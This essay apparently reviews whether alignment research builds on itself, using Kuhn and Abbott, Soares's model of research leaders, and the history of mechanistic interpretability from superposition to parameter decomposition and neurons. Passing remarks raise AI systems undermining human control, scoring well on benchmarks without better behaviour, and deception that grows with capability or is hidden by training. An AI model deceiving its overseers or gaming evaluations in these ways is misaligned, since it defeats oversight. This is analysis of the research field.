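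Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that even today's evidence is hard to interpret. She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on a company's alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training improved its behaviour or only its scores. She also finds most companies' safety claims too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

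The pessimists' argument is strong for claims about systems that could defeat all oversight, because no safe experiment fully reproduces that situation. It is weaker for the many views that also imply something about the next few generations of models. If someone thinks deception grows with capability, or that training against visible deception only hides it, they can say in advance what they expect to see in the next model. A wrong forecast would make the view somewhat less credible, which is one of the conditions that should discourage cycling. Few of the disagreements in TASTE or METR's reviews came with such forecasts.

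### Do alignment papers build on one another?

Even a well-tested result can be lost if later researchers do not use it. A search found no citation or text studies that measure whether alignment papers keep and extend earlier results. The available studies mostly count publications or trace who works with whom.

The largest of them, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), covers 6,442 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. This shows a social division between people who worry about different harms, but researchers can use each other's results without writing papers together. Like modularity, the percentage is consistent with both rivalry and differentiation. *What holds AI safety together?* traces co-authorship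 in 200 papers, and a reader suggested analysing citations too.

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, comes closer because it groups papers by their citations. These groups show which papers belong to the same literature, but not whether the later papers kept what the earlier ones had established.

Rapid growth would complicate any such study because it distorts both the age of citations and modularity scores. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, found that publications on AI safety increased quickly from 2020. They used Scopus, a database of academic publications, but many of the field's arguments appear in forum posts and company reports. A count that omitted those could miss both the original version of an idea and its rediscovery.

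Some of the relevant knowledge is never published in a usable form. According to Cotra, AI companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public papers and reports, which rarely contain enough detail for others to copy the work. One company may therefore spend months working out what another already knows.

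## Is alignment research pre-paradigmatic, in crisis or repeating itself?

Nobody has measured whether alignment papers build on one another, so researchers have had to judge their field from experience, and many call it pre-paradigmatic. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, explained the label by comparing the field with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are to solve. A complexity theorist can read a new paper without knowing who wrote it, because it will probably prove one of a few familiar kinds of result that every reader has been trained to handle. Readers of the Alignment Forum, a website where much of the field's work appears, had to start from the author's name. Alignment researchers had formed schools around particular people and laboratories, and researchers studying electricity before Franklin worked in much the same way.

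But Shimi did not want the field to adopt a paradigm quickly. He feared that researchers would either study an abstraction such as agency for decades without producing anything usable, or commit to one definition that left out part of the problem.

Eleni Angelou, a philosopher of science, also defends the label. She suspects that alignment is less unusual than it looks from the inside. Its researchers cannot yet observe the technology that worries them most, but she notes that scientists have often had to work out a theory before they could observe what it described.

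People also use the label "pre-paradigmatic" loosely. A member of the team that runs the forum LessWrong remarked that most people who apply it to alignment don't seem to have read Kuhn, and wasn't sure what they meant by it. The vagueness matters because Kuhn separates two situations that feel similar to the people in them. A field is pre-paradigmatic if its researchers have never agreed on the basics. If they did agree but the shared ideas have stopped working, the field is in crisis, and it already has a body of results to keep or lose.

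### Researchers who do not stack

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest research groups, described a problem that fits the first situation. He says researchers "stack" if a team four times as large finishes the job in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, alignment researchers with enough vision and drive to lead a programme don't stack, because each pursues a new direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, for example, did little to speed one another up. Soares thought assistants and like-minded colleagues could perhaps double one leader's pace. He had tried and failed to get several leaders to work in the same direction.

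He illustrated the consequence with a deliberately crude model in which every leader's approach would succeed after 30 years of study. The solution arrives 30 years after the first leader started, however many others join later with their own approaches. If four leaders could combine their efforts perfectly on one approach, they would need seven and a half years.

Soares admits that real paths differ in length, so extra leaders help a little, because one of them may have picked a short path. A simple assumption shows how little. If n leaders start together, and each path is equally likely to take any time from 20 to 40 years, the shortest path takes on average

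20 + 20/(n + 1) years.

That is 30 years for one leader, 24 for four and 22 for nine. No number of leaders brings it below 20.

The leaders make separate starts, as Kuhn's early schools did. They neither extend one another's work, which would be cumulative progress, nor return to abandoned positions, which would be cycling. Soares thinks fields often begin this way, and he attributes it more to how much there is to explore than to the researchers. He adds that some workable approaches may be visible only to people who grew up with the partial successes and failures of earlier ones. That would be a kind of accumulation, which his toy model leaves out.

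Researchers who start separately can later rediscover each other's ideas, because people who don't read one another don't know what others have tried. One commenter thought alignment researchers would have understood agents several years sooner if they had built on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others. In the commenter's view, they preferred to reinvent that work because doing so was more fun and earned more "karma", the points that forum readers award. The commenter added that universities force researchers to build on earlier work, because reviewers reject papers that don't. But the sociologists Abbott describes had such reviewers too, and they still built careers on rediscovery.

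Another reply disputed how general the problem was. It argued that several groups were already working on shared problems in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations, and in scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. An approach that a researcher had promoted for years without attracting anyone might simply be unproductive, and as AI improved, it should become clearer which directions were worth pursuing.

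Later work supports this for problems that have a score. In the August 2026 experiments, AI agents based nearly all their methods for reducing sycophancy on one earlier approach. But Soares was complaining about research on what makes alignment hard, which has no such score, and the reply doesn't answer most of that complaint.

### Why neurons looked tangled

Mechanistic interpretability has a long enough history to check for cycles. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), by Lee Sharkey, a researcher in the field, describes that history in Kuhn's terms, as two "waves", or small paradigms, followed by a crisis.

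A neural network's units are called neurons, and each produces a number, its activation, for every input. In the first wave, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers looked for the inputs that activated a neuron most strongly. Many of their colleagues doubted there was anything to find, so just showing that a neuron responded to something recognisable was a contribution. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to things that seem unrelated, were a problem for this approach. The most famous one responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

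The leading explanation was superposition. A network may store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern of activation across several neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and has to keep track of three features:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's activation by the number in that feature's row and adds the results. If only A is present, the activations are 1 and 0, so the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. Later units that ignore negative numbers will register A alone. If A and B are both present, their patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87. The readings are then about 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C, so the network registers the right features at half strength. This works well as long as features seldom occur together, but it makes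 neuron 1 hard for researchers to interpret, because the neuron takes part in all three features and no single label fits it.

The second wave began in 2022, when researchers studied superposition closely in toy networks and then looked for a way to undo it. They settled on the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's activations as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary of patterns. Its training minimises

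‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

Here x is the list of activations, each dᵢ is a pattern in the dictionary, and fᵢ is how strongly that pattern is present. The first part penalises an inaccurate copy of x, the second penalises using many patterns at once, and λ sets the balance between them. In the example, a successful autoencoder would learn the rows for A, B and C and describe the activations 1 and 0 as "A, at strength 1". In language models, researchers found many patterns that were much easier to label than neurons.

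They also found anomalies. When they enlarged the dictionary, one feature often split into several narrower ones, and they had no way to tell when to stop enlarging it. They had no satisfactory definition of a feature. They could not explain why features formed regular geometric arrangements, or agree on how to treat a feature spread over several layers.

The autoencoders also lost much of what the network had learned. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at one point in a language model with an autoencoder's copy usually left the model no better at predicting text than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought that outsiders missed this because papers reported the loss, a measure of prediction error, on an ordinary scale. On that scale, a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as a rise from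 4.5 to 5.0, although the first is much worse.

Researchers then got mixed results using the features for practical tasks. By June 2025, Sharkey thought the field had entered a crisis.

### One history, two readings

Researchers abandoned neurons, and later lost confidence in autoencoders, because of specific failures that they could describe but that were hard to fix, which fits Kuhn's account of a crisis. They also began to question their basic concepts, as Kuhn expects, and they still do. In November 2026, the pseudonymous CarolusRenniusVitellius argued in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that the field still needs a clearer account of what a circuit is. But Kuhn also noticed that research in a crisis resembles the disputes between pre-paradigm schools, so an argument over basic concepts can't show whether a field is in crisis or pre-paradigmatic.

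Sharkey thinks interpretability inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, so he doesn't consider it pre-paradigmatic. In the 1950s, neuroscientists worked out what a brain cell does by finding what it responds to. Neuroscientists also disable parts of a brain to see what changes, and interpretability researchers use both methods on artificial networks. Sharkey grants that someone who sees the field as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic.

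A reader of Abbott would see the same inheritance as evidence of forgetting. Neuroscientists had been describing polysemantic cells since perhaps 1998, under the name "mixed selectivity", and Bruno Olshausen and David Field had published on sparse coding, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, in 1996. Interpretability researchers therefore had a crisis over something neuroscientists already believed, and solved it with a method already in use in that field. A commenter on Sharkey's post added that the name "mechanistic interpretability" had served to separate the work from older research on explaining machine-learning models. That research had well-known weaknesses, and the commenter thought the new methods kept failing in the same ways.

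Abbott's model fits less well in other respects. Interpretability researchers took the idea of superposition from another field rather than returning to an idea they had once held and dropped. This is closer to the rediscovery that Abbott expects when disciplines divide and leave topics to each other. They could also do more with the idea than neuroscientists could, because anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight and activation, while the strength of connections in a brain is very hard to measure.

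Sharkey thinks that knowing more neuroscience would have saved the field some time, though not a huge amount, and that interpretability has since overtaken neuroscience as a source of useful ideas. Another commenter, who has a background in neuroscience, doubted that interpretability had borrowed so specifically from neuroscience, because the shared ideas date from decades when the two fields mixed freely, and scientists of every kind disable part of a system to see what happens.

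Kuhn's reading also has a weakness, because the person who declared the crisis was developing the possible replacement. Sharkey suggested that a third wave might come from parameter decomposition, which takes apart a network's weights instead of its activations. Adam Shai, another interpretability researcher, asked why this was so different. He replaced "parameter" with "activation" in part of the argument and found that it still made sense. Sharkey replied that he had not called the method a new paradigm, and that it was bound to resemble the second wave because he had designed it to solve the second wave's anomalies. Kuhn would accept that answer, but Abbott might see the familiar habit of exaggerating disagreements between closely related approaches.

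The commenter TsviBT raised a different objection, asking what, if "pre-paradigmatic" was the wrong word, people should call a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that really matter. Daniel Tan, another interpretability researcher, suggested saying that it "lacks good paradigms". TsviBT wanted a single word, arguing that a name helps people recognise a kind of field and think about how to work in it. Tan asked what a single word would add.

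Their disagreement is partly about vocabulary, but they also make different claims that can both be true. Sharkey makes the historical claim that interpretability researchers share concepts and methods, while TsviBT's claim is about whether those concepts are good enough for the purpose. Kuhn's scientists choose their own puzzles and can spend a century on them, but alignment researchers need answers to particular questions before dangerous systems exist. They could therefore have a healthy normal science and still fail to find those answers in time.

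### What became of the third wave?

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network doesn't need every part of its weights for every input. If one part stores the fact that the sky is blue, deleting that part should not affect an answer about something else. For example, a table of weights with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3) is the sum of one table with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) and another with rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). When the input is (1, 0), the second table contributes nothing, so deleting it doesn't change the output.

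In a real network the parts overlap, so a program has to search for them. It looks for simple parts that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. In theory, the requirement that they add up prevents endless splitting, a limit that a sparse autoencoder's dictionary doesn't have.

The first version of parameter decomposition, from January 2025, took too much memory because each part it split a network into was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a version that needed less memory that June, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended it to GPT-2-small, an early language model.

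Then Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took apart a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The 2025 version of the method was tested by deleting random combinations of the supposedly unnecessary parts. They instead searched for the combinations that do the most damage, a test that is much harder to pass by luck. They found less splitting than with the activation-based methods they compared. They also made sense of attention layers, which move information between words and which such methods had long struggled to explain. As a demonstration, they edited by hand the weights that the model used to predict emotions. According to Goodfire, the AI company where Sharkey and Bushnaq work, the whole model was broken down into about 10,000 parts.

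Within a year, the method had dealt with several of the anomalies on Sharkey's list, at least in a very small model. The papers are also a modest counterexample to Soares, since each version kept most of the previous one and people outside the original group contributed. But other researchers did not switch to the method, and the next big argument was about something else.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who also works at Goodfire, proposed going back to neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped to find the original evidence of superposition, which he now says he and his colleagues misread. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he thinks the cat-and-car neuron was detecting a V shape common to both. He also retrained the image classifier in which researchers had first studied the problem,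 using later improvements in design but the same size and training data. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent.

Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, when he counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in an earlier model. Much of the rise may come from better tools and newer models, but some may come from a change in what counts as one job. Cammarata admits that his figure depends on where he sets the threshold.

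*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that is easier to check. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in a larger Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. Another model, given short written descriptions of neurons, could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is fairly easy to tell apart.

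Newsroom America reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 models, allowing each the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose about twentyfold as the models grew, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. A complete explanation of one prediction might therefore get longer with every generation of models, even if each neuron were easy to describe.

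### Is the return to neurons a cycle?

Alignment research shows some signs of repeating itself. Researchers gave up on neurons around 2022, and some are now returning to them with a new term, "recursive generalization", which is Cammarata's name for how a neuron's role spreads during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata traces the idea to a subsection of a 2021 paper that he had worked on. Within five years researchers, including Cammarata, had forgotten it, whereas the sociologists Abbott describes usually take a generation to forget a result.

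Other facts count against a cycle. Abbott's model would predict an ambitious newcomer, but Cammarata is a veteran correcting his own mistake. The field had not forgotten neurons either, since Tigges and colleagues cite work on them from almost every year after 2020. Most importantly, the new work is an attempt to solve the problem that made researchers give up on neurons. If it succeeds, neurons will have returned as neural networks did in 2012, able to do what they could not do before. That is still uncertain, because nobody has yet shown that researchers can use neurons to do everything the newer methods allow, such as editing one behaviour predictably.

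The dispute has also become more precise. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, distinguishes a language model's residual stream, a running record that every layer reads and adds to, from the neurons inside the layers. She expects something like superposition in the stream, where space is short, but not in the neurons. One of her reasons is that parameter decomposition, an approach she contributed to, found fewer working parts than neurons in the layers that contain neurons. She thus uses a result from one approach as evidence about another, which Soares found missing among the field's leaders.

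Meanwhile, the second wave continues. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still use dictionaries of features and treat neurons as polysemantic. They study the stray connections that arise when many features share the residual stream, so they and Linsefors may largely agree about the stream itself.

### Does money make a difference?

Abbott would expect a growing field to open new specialties more often than it revives old disputes, and the number of publications on AI safety has been rising quickly. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (Latent.Space, February 2026) reported that Goodfire had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. This shows that interpretability researchers are not competing for a fixed number of university posts. However, one company's funding round is a poor guide to the budget of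 alignment research as a whole, and some of the money will go into products.

Some of the growth looks like differentiation. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes training networks in which each neuron has a few dozen connections instead of thousands, to make the networks less tangled from the start. This work doesn't conflict with research on ordinary networks. But researchers who analyze neurons, dictionaries or weights make competing claims about the same networks, and they have reopened an old question despite the funding.

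Plentiful funding may have made the dispute gentler. Goodfire employs both Cammarata and the main developers of parameter decomposition, so neither side has to defeat the other to keep its jobs. A sharp fall in funding would be a fair test of this explanation, because Abbott's model implies that one side would then drive out the other and have to take over its problems.

Goodfire also has a financial interest in the claim that networks are easy to read, because it sells interpretability tools and the claim would please its customers and investors. This is a reason to want tests by outsiders, such as the one on 23 models, but it isn't evidence that Cammarata is wrong.

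Growth also brings in newcomers, many of whom start with interpretability because the experiments are quick and need little computing power. They can publish before reading much of the older work, which makes rediscovery more likely even when researchers have enough funding.

### Advice for a funder or a newcomer

Kuhn's account favours convergence, so a funder who followed it would pay for work on shared problems with agreed tests. For example, researchers who study neurons, dictionaries and weights could all analyse the same language model, then try to predict its behaviour on new inputs or change one behaviour without affecting the others. A newcomer would join a productive group, study the best of its solved problems, and choose a puzzle whose answer other people would use.

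A follower of Abbott, who wants no useful approach to stay out of use for long, would worry about what everyone else is neglecting. The funder would keep some money for unfashionable work. For example, the researchers who kept studying neurons after 2022 gave Goodfire something to build on when opinion shifted. The funder would also pay for textbooks and surveys that explain why, and under what conditions, people dropped an approach. The newcomer would read some neuroscience and some older research on explaining machine-learning models before naming a discovery. Sharkey's estimate suggests that such reading saves only a modest amount of time, but it doesn't take much either.

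Soares's toy model can illustrate how the choice between one shared approach and several separate ones depends on the chance that each approach works. Suppose a funder can support four researchers, and any approach that works takes one person 30 years. If all four join one approach and only double its speed, they finish in 15 years, compared with 30 if they work separately. Convergence is therefore clearly better if the approach is sound. But if each approach has a one in four chance of working, independently of the others, the united team fails 75 per cent of the time, while four separate approaches all fail only about 32 per cent of the time (0.75⁴).

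Funders should therefore concentrate their money where they can tell good approaches from bad ones and spread it where they can't. In the August 2026 study, the safety researchers who judged proposals agreed barely more often than chance, which is an argument for spreading money wherever no test exists. In the LessWrong team's discussion of paradigms, one participant hoped that better reviews and debates would help researchers agree on what counts as progress, while the other feared that any rating system would end up measuring popularity.

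A commenter there suggested checking how reliable such judgements are by listing older results that researchers now consider real advances and looking up what colleagues thought of them at the time.
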